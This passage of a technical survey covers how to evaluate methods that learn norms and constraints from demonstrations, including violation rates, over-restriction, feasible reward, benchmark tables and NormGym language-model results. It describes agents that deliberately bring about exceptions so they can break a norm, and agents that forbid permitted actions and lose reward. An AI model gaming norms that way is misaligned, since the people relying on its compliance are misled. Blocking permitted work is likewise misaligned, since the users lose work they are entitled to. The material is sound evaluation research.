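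In one of their examples, an agent chooses between actions with rewards of 0 and 2, with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward. Without constraints, it would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint limits this to 75%, so it chooses that action exactly 75% of the time. It would do the same if the action's reward were 5 or 1,000. A learner that knows the limit can therefore conclude only that the rewards differ by at least 1.1, while one that ignores the limit would conclude that they differ by exactly 1.1.

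If the better action were worth only 0.5 more than the other, the agent would choose it about 62% of the time. The limit would not bind, and an observer could infer the difference of 0.5 exactly from the agent's behaviour. But an observer who did not already know about the limit could not discover it from this behaviour.

Even without constraints, the reward is identifiable only up to "potential shaping", which adds a term to each step:

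η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

Here η is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and η is 2 in one room and 0 elsewhere. Entering the room then lowers the reward by 1.8, and leaving it one step later raises the reward by 2, which is worth 1.8 after discounting. The two amounts cancel, so the best behaviour stays the same. A tester who counts every penalty as a ban would still mark the room as forbidden. The ten-room house avoids this problem because its reward learner subtracts reward for entering rooms and gives nothing back for leaving.

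Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that binding constraints add a further ambiguity, because adding a positive multiple of a binding constraint's cost to any reward that fits gives another reward that fits. Under their conditions, a learned reward is guaranteed to work for nearby transition probabilities and for all constraint limits only if the evidence determines it up to a constant. In a world with more than one state, that never happens if the learner may use any reward table, but it can happen if the designer restricts the reward to a suitable set of features.

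### A procedure for separating the scores

The tester knows the true norms and usually the demonstrators' rewards, so the tester can work out in advance which norms the recordings could reveal.

1. For each demonstration task, plan once with all the true norms and once without each norm or group of overlapping norms. Mark a norm as binding if the best behaviour changes in at least one task.
2. If the demonstrators are noisy, calculate the probability p that a run would break the norm if it did not exist. The chance that n independent recordings contain no such run is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is above, say, 5%, treat the norm as non-binding. Room 1 needs two recordings of trip 1 to pass. Room 3, with the reward of 1 used above, would need about 24,000 recordings of trip 4.
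3. Report recall separately for binding and non-binding norms.
4. Sort the learned prohibitions that are not true norms. Count one as an error if compliant demonstrators did what it forbids, or if the evidence rules it out in some other way. If no evidence contradicts it, count it as undecided and leave it out of precision.

Chou and colleagues have a useful check for undecided cells on a grid. For each cell, one search assumes that the cell is permitted and looks for a set of forbidden cells that fits the evidence. If there is none, the cell must be forbidden. A second search assumes that the cell is forbidden, and if it finds no such set, the cell must be permitted. If both searches succeed, the cell is undecided.

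In the ten-room house, leaving out room 3 changes the scores as follows.

| | F1, all rooms | F1 without room 3 | Recall, binding (rooms 1 and 2) | Recall, non-binding (room 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Constraint learner | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reward learner, any penalty counts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward learner, only penalties above 1 count | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

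The rule learner, which had led the constraint learner, now ties with it. With a cut at 1, the reward learner also ties with them, because its advantage came entirely from room 3.

These figures assume that the recordings show people entering rooms 4 and 5, which makes the rule learner's bans on those rooms errors. If nobody was ever recorded there, the recordings can't settle whether either ban is correct, and leaving both out as well would raise the rule learner's F1 to 1.00. Excusing only one kind of mistake for lack of evidence, such as missed norms but not unsupported bans, favours either cautious or permissive learners, depending on which kind is excused.

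### Whether to leave non-binding norms out

The case for leaving out norms the evidence could not have revealed is that otherwise the score partly measures luck. Two learners with the same evidence about room 3 have observed no behaviour from which to infer the right answer. There is also a theoretical argument from Lindner and colleagues, who show that, with enough optimal demonstrations, their method loses no reward if the test tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks and all rewards are linear in the features. Under those conditions, anything the demonstrations never reveal makes no difference to the best policy.

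But robots often get new tasks. If a later trip offers a reward of 20 for going through room 3, the rule learner and the constraint learner will both go in. Lindner and colleagues tested such a change in a driving simulator, where the demonstrations showed left and right turns and the test rewarded going straight. Their method stayed safe because it accepts only policies that the demonstrations show to be safe. When its optimiser found no acceptable policy, the car stopped before the intersection and earned no reward.

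Learners can also reach correct conclusions beyond their evidence if they start with good assumptions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), a follow-up to the 2018 paper by the same three researchers, assumes that the forbidden region has a known type of shape. A state counts as unsafe if every shape of that type that fits the evidence includes it, so the evidence can show that a state is unsafe even when no detour could have singled it out.

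Zhang and colleagues show how much such an assumption can help. They told their program that a simulated running robot must not go further back than some limit, and gave it one demonstration. The program estimated the limit at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. From that estimate, it could classify every position behind the limit as forbidden, including those no demonstrator approached. With a four-legged robot, the program estimated the limit at −2.05 instead of −3, so it wrongly forbade the positions between those two values.

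A learner deserves credit for assumptions like these only if they are its own. A tester who gives one learner the correct type of constraint should give it to the others too.

A tester can separate good assumptions from blanket caution by scoring the learners on every place the evidence leaves open, including the permitted ones. Suppose nobody was recorded in rooms 3, 6, 9 or 10, and only room 3 is forbidden. The reward learner penalises only room 3 and is right about all four, while Oren and Meneguzzi's violation-tolerant program would forbid all four and be right about one. Both have a recall of 1.00 for the non-binding norm. Four rooms are too few to rule out luck, so the tester should repeat this over many houses with different rooms occupied.

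Recall on binding norms is the better main figure for comparing learning methods, because it depends on how each method used its evidence. Someone choosing a robot for a building with unfamiliar tasks also needs recall on non-binding norms, preferably along with tests that give the robot a reason to enter room 3.

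## Violation rate and over-restriction in behaviour

As a classifier, the reward learner in the ten-room house can have an F1 of 1.00, yet it still enters two occupied bedrooms. To score behaviour instead of verdicts, a tester turns each learned norm into a policy and checks what the policy does:

1. Give every learned norm to the same planner, with the same payoffs and training time.
2. Run the resulting policies in the test world from the same starting points.
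3. Check the runs against the true norm, and record which better options each agent gave up.

Using the same planner matters because methods often come with their own. Three of the four constraint learners in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* pass their constraints to an algorithm that maximises reward within a limit on constraint violations. The fourth adds the logarithm of each action's safety score to the reward, which puts a very large penalty on actions that score as unsafe. On two simulated highway tasks, this method had the lowest violation rate, but its cars left the road much more often than the other methods' cars. The researchers attribute the poor driving to the penalties, so it may reflect how the method applied its norm rather than what it learned.

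In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in a transfer test. They took the constraints that three methods had learned from a four-legged robot and trained two new robots under each method's constraints, using the same algorithm throughout.

### Violations per step, per run and per opportunity

Papers calculate violation rates with different denominators. Anwar and colleagues report the average number of violations per time step. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, divide the number of violating steps in all test runs by the total number of steps. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference* uses the share of runs that contain any violation, as do Cho and colleagues. A tester can also calculate violations per opportunity, the number of times an agent broke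 the norm divided by the number of times it could have.

Run length affects these rates differently. Suppose robot A must always keep its distance from people and fails to do so on a random 1% of steps. Robot B enters one occupied bedroom per run for one step, then waits in the hall until the run ends.

| | Per step | Per run | Per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A, 25 steps | 1% | 22% | 1% |
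| Robot A, 50 steps | 1% | 39% | 1% |
| Robot B, 25 steps | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot B, 50 steps | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Robot A's rate per run is 1 − 0.99ᵀ for a run of T steps, so it rises with run length even though the chance of a violation at each step stays at 1%. Robot B's rate per step halves because the robot spends longer in the hall.

In some tasks, Cho and colleagues' test runs were twice as long as their training runs (50 steps instead of 25 for navigation, and 60 instead of 30 for inserting a peg). The extra steps may explain some of the increase in violations in new environments. The longer runs don't affect comparisons between methods in the same test.

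Rates per step also depend on how long each violation lasts. One of the benchmark's simulated robots must not go back past a certain line, and its runs last up to 1,000 steps. In a full-length run, it is in violation for about 90% of the steps if it crosses the line for good after 100 steps, and about 10% if it crosses after 900. The rate per run is 100% either way. A tester should count steps if a longer violation is worse, as with standing in someone's bedroom, and count events if it isn't.

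If the test world ends each run at the first violation, no run can contain more than one. Anwar and colleagues therefore measured violations in a version of the world where runs continue after a violation, and measured reward in a version where they end.

Jang and colleagues' formula pools steps across runs, so long runs get more weight. Suppose one run has 5 violations in 10 steps and another has none in 90. Their formula gives 5%, but the average of the two runs' own rates is 25%. A robot that gets stuck somewhere harmless can lower its pooled rate, because the extra steps add no violations.

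These rates don't distinguish a slight breach from a serious one. Cho and colleagues also report how far each run fell short of satisfying the true formula, counting compliant runs as zero. In the peg task, most of their method's runs in new environments broke the norm, but the average shortfall was small.

A large number of runs can also make a rate look more certain than it is. Cho and colleagues did 100,000 test runs for a navigation norm, but with only ten learned rules. If the method sometimes learns a bad rule, thousands of runs under that rule give little information about how often it learns one.

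### Tempting trips

In the ten-room house, each trip is one run. A trip offers an opportunity if one of its routes goes through an occupied bedroom, and the opportunity is tempting if that route is worth more than the best permitted one. Trips 1 and 2 both offer tempting opportunities. If trip 4 also offered a route through room 3 for a reward of 1, that would be an opportunity but not a tempting one.

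The constraint learner breaks the norm on one of the two tempting trips, and the reward learner breaks it on both. If the tester added 96 trips like trip 4, the reward learner's violation rate over all trips would drop from 50% to 2%, but its rate on tempting trips would still be 100%. *NormGym* avoids this dilution by making every episode tempting.

The tester should identify the tempting trips from the true norm and the payoffs before running any learner, so that every learner's violation rate has the same denominator. In longer runs, an agent's earlier choices affect which opportunities it meets, so the tester should report the number of opportunities as well as the rate.

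### Over-restriction

A learner that forbids everything never breaks a prohibition, as long as it has a harmless alternative such as taking the detour or standing still. Its violation rate is therefore zero under any of these definitions, except that the rate per opportunity is undefined if the learner never has an opportunity to break a prohibition.

To detect this, the tester must also measure over-restriction in behaviour, which is the share of occasions on which the agent gave up a better permitted option because of the learned norm. The tester can check each occasion by running the same planner with the true norm. If that route is permitted and worth more than the one the agent took, the occasion counts as over-restriction. On trip 2, the planner with the true norm goes to room 4 and earns a reward of 9, but the rule learner takes the detour and earns 4.

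| | Violations, all trips | Violations, tempting trips | Over-restriction, trips | Over-restriction, permitted rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 7 |
| Constraint learner | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| Reward learner | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| Everything forbidden | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 |
| Everything allowed | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 |

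When only violations are counted, the rule learner scores the same as a rule that bans every room. The reward learner scores the same as a learner with no norm, because the amounts it subtracts are too small to change any of its routes.

The last column counts wrongly forbidden rooms, so it is the standard false positive rate from the classifier scores. Unlike the figure for trips, it doesn't depend on which trips the tester chooses, because a wrong ban counts even if it interferes with none of them. If no trip had a route through room 4 or 5, the rule learner's over-restriction would be 0 of 4 by trips but still 2 of 7 by rooms.

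Published results suggest that over-restriction is a real problem. In Anwar and colleagues' transfer test, robots trained with the constraints from two of the methods never broke the norm, but they earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraints, even though that robot's runs ended as soon as it broke the norm. Both methods would have had perfect scores if the paper had reported only violations. Similarly, one method that Cho and colleagues tested had a fairly low violation rate at wiping a surface, partly because it often got stuck at the start.

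But low reward is only indirect evidence of over-restriction. Anwar and colleagues infer from it that the two methods forbade too many actions, but a planner that handles an unusual cost function badly could also produce low reward. Jang and colleagues, citing Anwar and colleagues, give the same explanation for two weak methods in their own experiments. Counting the better permitted options that the robots did not take would test this explanation directly.

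Jang and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reaches its goal without a violation. This detects an agent that refuses to move, but not one that takes unnecessary detours. In the ten-room house, an agent that takes the detour still reaches its goal, so the rule learner and the ban on every room both have a success rate of 4 out of 4. The reward lost to detours has to be measured separately.

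### Agents that avoid the norm

An agent can also keep its violation rate low by deliberately bringing about an exception to the norm. Alcaraz (2026) studies this behaviour, which he calls norm avoidance, in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In one example, a version of Pac-Man forbids the player to eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the best strategy is to go and stand next to orange ghosts. In another, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is running late, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds to make up the time.

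Both agents have a violation rate of zero. Alcaraz therefore separates non-compliance, which is doing what the norm normally forbids, from violation, which is non-compliance when no exception applies. A tester can count non-compliance under an exception separately, then check whether the agent caused the exception. Alcaraz defines an agent as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely.

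Causing an exception to a norm isn't always wrong. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than the ideal amount from a shared local supply. Using less in order to buy cheap electricity and store it is norm avoidance. But if the household used less because it gave some to its neighbours, Alcaraz considers the purchase acceptable, since the household could not have helped them without triggering the exception.

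He tested three remedies on six small cases. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, and the most elaborate remedy did so in all six. The evidence is limited because he built the cases around the same conditions that the remedies use. He also accepts that people might disagree about the right answer in the generous household case.

Alcaraz expects agents that learn from demonstrations to be free of this problem if the demonstrators don't avoid norms themselves. That is plausible for a program that copies behaviour, but less so for a rule learner, because a planner that maximises reward can exploit an exception in a learned rule just as it can in a handwritten one.

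An agent can avoid an obligation by staying away from whatever would trigger it. A robot that never takes the key can't break the norm about returning it. In the world of orchards and rivers, a cleaner that never goes near the river never finds it polluted, so it never has to clean. Alcaraz's definition doesn't cover these cases, because the agent never does anything non-compliant. The violation rate per run is zero, and the rate per opportunity is undefined because the agent never had an opportunity to violate the norm.

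Whether this is a fault depends on the norm's purpose. Leaving the key on its hook harms nobody, but the other agents need someone to clean the river. A tester can compare how often the obligation arises for the agent and for the demonstrators. A planner with the true norm is a poor comparison, because it may also stay away from the river if cleaning reduces its reward. Starting some runs with the obligation already in force also helps, because the agent must then either fulfil or break it.

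### Separating planner errors from norm errors

An agent may break the true norm because it learned the wrong norm or because its planner failed to follow the right one. To separate these causes, the tester can run the planner with the true norm in the same tests. Running the planner with no norm is also useful.

Suppose the planner breaks the norm in 50% of runs when given no norm, 20% when given the learned norm and 8% when given the true norm. The learned norm then prevented 30 of the 42 percentage points of violations that the true norm would have prevented, or 71%. Because the planner breaks even the true norm in 8% of runs, 8 of the 20 percentage points of violations under the learned norm are not evidence against the learner.

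These controls can also reveal unsuitable tests. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considered speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second for its highway tasks. The traffic data came from German motorways without a speed limit, and in many scenarios the car was already above the proposed limit at the start, so no learner could have avoided a violation. The paper also considered minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres between cars, but even a planner with the true norm often drove off the road to keep such a large gap. The final tasks use a limit of 40 metres per second and a gap of 20 metres.

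A planner can break the true norm less often when it uses a learned norm than when it uses the true one, because a norm that is too strict can compensate for the planner's errors. Suppose a robot must stay a metre away from people but drifts up to 10 centimetres off its path. With the true norm, it will sometimes come too close. If it has learned a distance of 1.2 metres, it never will, although the learned norm is wrong. Similarly, when the researchers added moderate random noise to the robots' movements in the benchmark, two methods learned stricter constraints and broke the true norm less often. A tester therefore still needs to report over-restriction, even after allowing for planner errors.

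The tester can also check whether the learned norm forbade each violation. If the tester keeps only runs that obeyed the learned rule, as Cho and colleagues did in the peg task, any remaining violations must come from errors in the rule. But the rule may have been easiest to obey in those runs, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would break the norm in normal use.

When the output is a reward function, this check can also make a learning error look like a planning error. In the ten-room house, the reward learner subtracts reward for rooms 1 and 2 but still enters both, because the subtractions are too small to keep those rooms off the best routes. The planner correctly chose the best routes under the learned rewards. With the true norm, the same planner goes through rooms 7 and 4 and breaks no norm.

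## Task performance against norm violation

On the four trips, the rule learner earns a mean payoff of 6.5 and never breaks the true norm. The constraint learner earns 9.5 but breaks the norm on 25% of trips, and the reward learner earns 10 but breaks it on 50%. Neither payoff nor violation rate is a good score alone, because an agent can raise its payoff by ignoring the norm and lower its violation rate by staying out of every room.

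A tester can keep mean payoff and violation rate separate by plotting each learner on a graph with one score on each axis. One learner dominates another if it does at least as well on both scores and better on at least one. A learner is undominated if no other learner in the comparison dominates it.

| | Mean payoff | Violation rate (trips) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 6.5 | 0% |
| Constraint learner | 9.5 | 25% |
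| Reward learner | 10 | 50% |
| Everything forbidden | 4 | 0% |
| Planner with the true norm | 9.25 | 0% |

None of the three learners dominates another. The rule learner dominates the ban on every room, which has the same violation rate. The planner with the true norm dominates the rule learner but not the constraint learner, which earns 0.25 more on average because it enters room 2. No compliant agent can earn more than 9.25 on these trips, so any higher mean is a sign that the learner broke the norm.

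The tester can compare learners by dominance without deciding how much extra payoff would make up for a violation. Anyone who wants more payoff and fewer violations has to agree that a dominant learner is better than the one it dominates, but often neither learner dominates the other. To choose among undominated learners, the tester has to judge how payoff and violations compare.

### Setting a limit on violations

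One option is to set a limit on violations and choose the learner with the highest payoff within it. This follows the logic of constrained MDPs. In the ten-room house, the rule learner wins if the limit is below 25%, the constraint learner wins from 25% up to 50%, and the reward learner wins from 50%. The tester should therefore fix the limit before seeing the results. The tester should also report how close each learner came to the limit, because a limit of 25% excludes a learner with a violation rate of 26%, even though it is only slightly worse than one with 25%.

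In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a suite of 18 simulated control tasks that keeps reward and safety costs separate. They argue against combining the two into one reward during training, because a designer can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also ran algorithms that ignore the costs, to confirm that agents that performed the tasks well were not automatically safe.

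Ray and colleagues recommend three measurements: the final policy's task performance, whether it satisfies the constraints, and the average cost over all of training. They include the third because agents that learn by trial and error can do harm while they learn. OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks compare only the final policy's reward and cost.

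Learners that only watch recordings break no norms while learning, so task performance and norm violations after training are enough to score them. If a learner practises among people, the tester should also report its violations during practice as a third number. Two robots may match on the first two numbers although one walked in on 5 people while learning and the other on 200.

### Payoff earned without a violation

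A tester can also combine payoff and compliance into one number by counting only the payoff earned without breaking the norm. Researchers call this feasible reward, but they calculate it in different ways. The tester can score a run with a violation as zero, leave such runs out of the average, or count only the reward collected before the first violation.

| | Mean payoff | Violating trips count as 0 | Violating trips left out | Joint success |
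|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 100% |
| Constraint learner | 9.5 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 75% |
| Reward learner | 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 50% |

The constraint learner leads if a trip with a violation earns nothing, but the reward learner leads if the tester leaves those trips out, because its two remaining trips each earned 10. Leaving them out is a poor choice, since a learner can then break the norm on every difficult trip without lowering its score.

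Reward before the first violation depends on when the violation happens. If the robot makes all four trips in one run, the rule learner collects 26, the constraint learner collects 8 before it enters room 2 on trip 2, and the reward learner collects nothing because it enters room 1 on trip 1. If the order of the trips is reversed, the rule learner still collects 26, but the other two collect 20 each. The learned norms are the same in both orders, so the tester should randomise the order.

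When rewards are negative, counting a violating run as zero can also reward a robot for breaking the norm. If the robot loses 1 unit of reward per minute until it finishes a job, a compliant run that takes 20 minutes scores −20, while a run that breaks the norm scores 0. The tester can avoid this by giving every violating run a score below the worst compliant one.

Joint success, the last column of the table, is the share of runs that complete the task without a violation. Jang and colleagues call this the success rate. The rule learner scores highest, at 100%, because detours don't count against it. Joint success is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs. It suits tasks with a clear finish, such as delivering a parcel, better than tasks where the agent can always do a little more.

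### Four constraint learners on seven tasks

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the first common benchmark for constraint learning in 2022, with violation rate and feasible reward as the two metrics. Five of its tasks use simulated robots, and the other two are the highway tasks with a speed limit and a minimum gap between cars. In most of the robot tasks, the reward depends on the distance moved, and the robot must not cross a line in the easier direction. The researchers trained experts with the true constraints and kept only the runs that satisfied them.

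The benchmark compares four methods:

- BC2L trains a classifier to distinguish the experts' runs from the learner's.
- GACL is the one that penalises unsafe actions through the reward instead of setting a limit.
- MECL extends Scobee and Sastry's method to continuous movement.
- VICRL, the researchers' own method, learns a probability distribution over constraints, and the agent has to satisfy constraints drawn from it.

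Each cell below gives the mean feasible reward and the violation rate per run. The last column applies the dominance test to these averages.

| | BC2L | GACL | MECL | VICRL | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 870 / 47% | 3,478 / 0% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% | VICRL |
| Ant (four legs) | 11,956 / 0% | 7,214 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% | BC2L, VICRL |
| Pendulum (pole on a cart) | 5.7 / 58% | 0.9 / 100% | 1.0 / 73% | 6.6 / 39% | VICRL |
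| Walker (two legs) | 49 / 0% | 28 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% | BC2L, MECL, VICRL |
| Swimmer | 142 / 84% | 578 / 42% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% | GACL |
| Highway, speed limit | −0.3 / 33% | −19 / 14% | 1.0 / 31% | −0.9 / 24% | GACL, MECL, VICRL |
| Highway, minimum gap | 3.8 / 33% | −17 / 19% | 2.2 / 41% | 4.6 / 31% | GACL, VICRL |

One method dominates all the others on three of the seven tasks. On the other four, the choice depends on how the tester weighs reward against violations. With Walker, VICRL earns nearly twice as much reward as BC2L but breaks the norm in 7% of runs, while BC2L never does. On the highway with a minimum gap, GACL breaks the norm less often than VICRL but earns far less, because its cars often leave the road. In both comparisons, the differences in reward and violations are reported as statistically significant. Results varied widely, though. The standard deviation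 of VICRL's reward with Walker is about 94, as large as its mean.

The benchmark's explanation of its metrics defines feasible reward as the reward collected before the first violation, but its captions define it as the reward from runs without violations. The Pendulum results fit the first definition better. GACL has a feasible reward of 0.9 there, even though it broke the norm in every run and so had no violation-free runs to average. Feasible reward therefore already partly penalizes violations, and a tester who subtracts a further penalty for the violation rate counts them twice.

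The Pendulum figures also show that a method can dominate its rivals and still perform badly. VICRL dominates with a feasible reward of 6.6 and a violation rate of 39%. The cart earns 0.1 per step on the right and up to 1 per step on the left, but it must not go more than 0.015 to the left of centre. A cart that stayed on the right for a full 100-step run would earn about 10 with no violations, and one that learned the limit exactly could earn close to 100 by balancing the pole just inside it.

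The researchers also tested the methods on demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of runs broke the norm. As this share increased, violation rates rose and feasible rewards fell, especially for BC2L and GACL. MECL performed best, but it also did much worse at 80%. In another test, the cars had to learn the speed limit and the minimum gap together. They earned much less reward than with either norm alone, but their violation rates stayed about the same, so measuring only violations would not have revealed this difficulty.

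### Learners with adjustable strictness

Some learners have a setting that controls how strict they are, so each can reach several points in the plane. In the ten-room house, a tester could add such a setting to the reward learner by multiplying all its subtractions by a number k.

| k | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Mean payoff | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.33 | room 1 | room 2 | 10 | 50% |
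| Between 1.33 and 2 | room 7 | room 2 | 9.5 | 25% |
| Above 2 | room 7 | room 4 | 9.25 | 0% |

With k above 2, the reward learner does as well as the planner with the true norm and dominates the rule learner.

An area-based score summarises all the settings in one number. The tester finds the highest payoff the learner can reach within each limit on the violation rate, then averages these payoffs over a range of limits. If the learner has no setting within a limit, the tester can assume the robot takes the detour on every trip and earns 4.

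For limits from 0% to 50%, the reward learner scores 9.4, the constraint learner 6.75 and the rule learner 6.5. For limits from 0% to 30%, the constraint learner falls to 4.9, below the rule learner, because it can't meet most of those limits. The tester should therefore base the range on the violation rates that would be acceptable in use.

Area-based scores measure what a learner could do if somebody chose the right setting. Whoever chose it would need to know that k should be above 2, which the demonstrations might not show. As with classifier thresholds, it is fairer to choose each learner's setting on separate trips.

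*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a constraint learner with a more meaningful setting, a confidence level chosen by the user. At 70%, for example, the method aims to return a constraint that has a 70% chance of being at least as strict as the true one.

The method estimates the share of people who would judge a run to be safe, and represents its uncertainty about this share with a beta distribution. It uses a cautious estimate rather than the average, set so that the true share is higher than the estimate with a chosen probability, the confidence level. If a run closely resembles two demonstrations and nothing counts against it, the distribution is Beta(3, 1), and the estimate is 0.67 at 70% confidence and 0.46 at 90%. If the run resembles nine demonstrations, the estimates rise to 0.89 and 0.79. Requiring higher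 confidence therefore makes the learner stricter, while more demonstrations make it less strict at the same confidence level.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on the same seven tasks, with extra noise in the robots' movements. At 70% confidence, violation rates fell below 30% for every robot except the pendulum. For the Walker robot, they tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with 150 demonstrations at each level. Both the violation rate and the reward fell as confidence rose. At 80% confidence, more demonstrations increased the reward while the violation rate stayed below 20%.

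A 70% confidence level describes the constraint, and the planner may not follow even a correct constraint perfectly, so the level doesn't guarantee that at most 30% of runs will break the norm. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a policy without violations. They found that levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance on these tasks. The comparison with rival methods would be more convincing if they had chosen the level on other tasks, because those methods had no such setting to adjust.

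### Learning hidden norms in NormGym

*NormGym* uses joint success as its main score. The newcomer spends its 200 learning steps in a simulated café. The norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't rely on customs it already knows. For instance, a norm may allow agents to move only on even-numbered turns, or require them to leave by the door assigned to their group. During the learning steps, at least one other agent breaks the norm, and a red cross marks each agent that does.

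The newcomer's final written belief then stays fixed for six test episodes. Three take place in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in an unfamiliar place such as a library or bank. With 50 norms, this makes 300 test episodes. Each task has two goals, such as going to the counter and then leaving, and the newcomer has 100 steps to complete both.

Task success is the average share of goals completed, so an agent that reaches one of its two goals gets half credit. Joint success requires reaching both goals without violating any norms.

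| | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Planner with the norm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Planner without the norm | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on task success, but GPT-5.6 Sol scores much higher on joint success. Because of the half credit, the published figures give only a range for how often each model finished its task but broke the norm. In the café, that range is 57% to 66% of episodes for Gemini and 29% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The planner without the norm has perfect task success but no joint success, because the shortest route in every episode breaks the norm.

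GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café rises from 44.0% to 90.7% when it is told the norm, so most of its failures come from not learning the norm. Telling it the norm is the same control as giving a planner the true norm to separate the planner's errors from the learner's.

The ranking also depends on the kind of norm. The table gives joint success in the café for each of *NormGym*'s four families.

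| | Access (12 norms) | Procedure (11) | Coordination (16) | Allocation (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% |

The coordination norms all concern the shape of a queue, and they account for Claude Opus 5's lead. Over the other 34 norms, GPT-5.6 Sol has a joint success of 54.9% and Claude Opus 5 has 50.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol can follow queueing norms when told them, so it mainly has trouble working them out. Reporting only the overall average would hide this, and a different mix of norms could change which model scores higher.

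The researchers also recruited 50 people, who each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The human joint success of 88% counts only the best performance on each norm. It shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but it isn't comparable with the models' averages.

A model could achieve good joint success by copying what others do instead of learning which behaviour the community punishes. To test this, the researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the two that banned a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the other agents' habitual pauses for queueing.

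Joint success can also hide large differences in behaviour. The researchers trained small networks to estimate the value of each action, with a reward of 10 per goal and a penalty of 20 per violation. In the café, one type of network had a task success of 10.7% and a joint success of 8.0%. When trained without penalties for violations and collisions, it had a task success of 100% and a joint success of 6.7%. Joint success differed by only two episodes out of 150, but the networks trained with penalties waited on about 55% of their steps and did nothing but wait in 19% of episodes. The networks trained without penalties completed every task and usually broke the norm.

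### Training a model to follow unfamiliar norms

*NormGym* trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. It tried four kinds of training: judging other agents' moves, a mixture of acting and judging, choosing the hidden norm from a list, and choosing a compliant action. It trained a separate version of the model for each family of norms. The table compares accuracy on the training exercise, measured with the 17 new norms, with performance in full café episodes.

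| Training | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | 0% |
| Choosing the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| Choosing an action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 43.1% | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 53.4% → 79.9% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Acting and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 44.1% | 13.7% |

Every kind of training raised accuracy on its own exercise by at least 26 percentage points, but raised joint success much less. Training the model to choose actions nearly doubled its task success and barely changed its joint success, so it mostly learned to complete its tasks. After training, the models still hardly revised their beliefs when they saw other agents comply or get sanctioned.

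The mixture's lead is based on few episodes. With 17 norms and three episodes each, 13.7% is 7 of 51 episodes and 2.0% is one. The researchers also had three of the four versions imitate successful runs before the main training, but the version that only judged moves started from the original model. Its joint success of 0% may therefore partly reflect a lack of practice at acting.

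## Measuring the value lost by acting on the learned norm

Regret measures how much worse an agent does by acting on the learned norm than it would have done with the true one. A tester can calculate it in four steps:

1. Fix the true objective J, which gives every policy a value in the test tasks.
2. Find π*, the best policy under J.
3. Give the learned norm to a planner and record the policy π̂ that it produces.
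4. Evaluate both policies under J and subtract:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Only step 3 uses the learned norm, so the norm can take any format a planner can use. In the ten-room house, a ban on red doors, a forbidden room and a set of subtractions each lead to four routes, and the tester calculates the value of every route in the same way.

### Inverse learning error

Regret has an ancestor in reward learning. Arora and Doshi recommend a measure called inverse learning error,

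‖V_E − V_L‖ₚ

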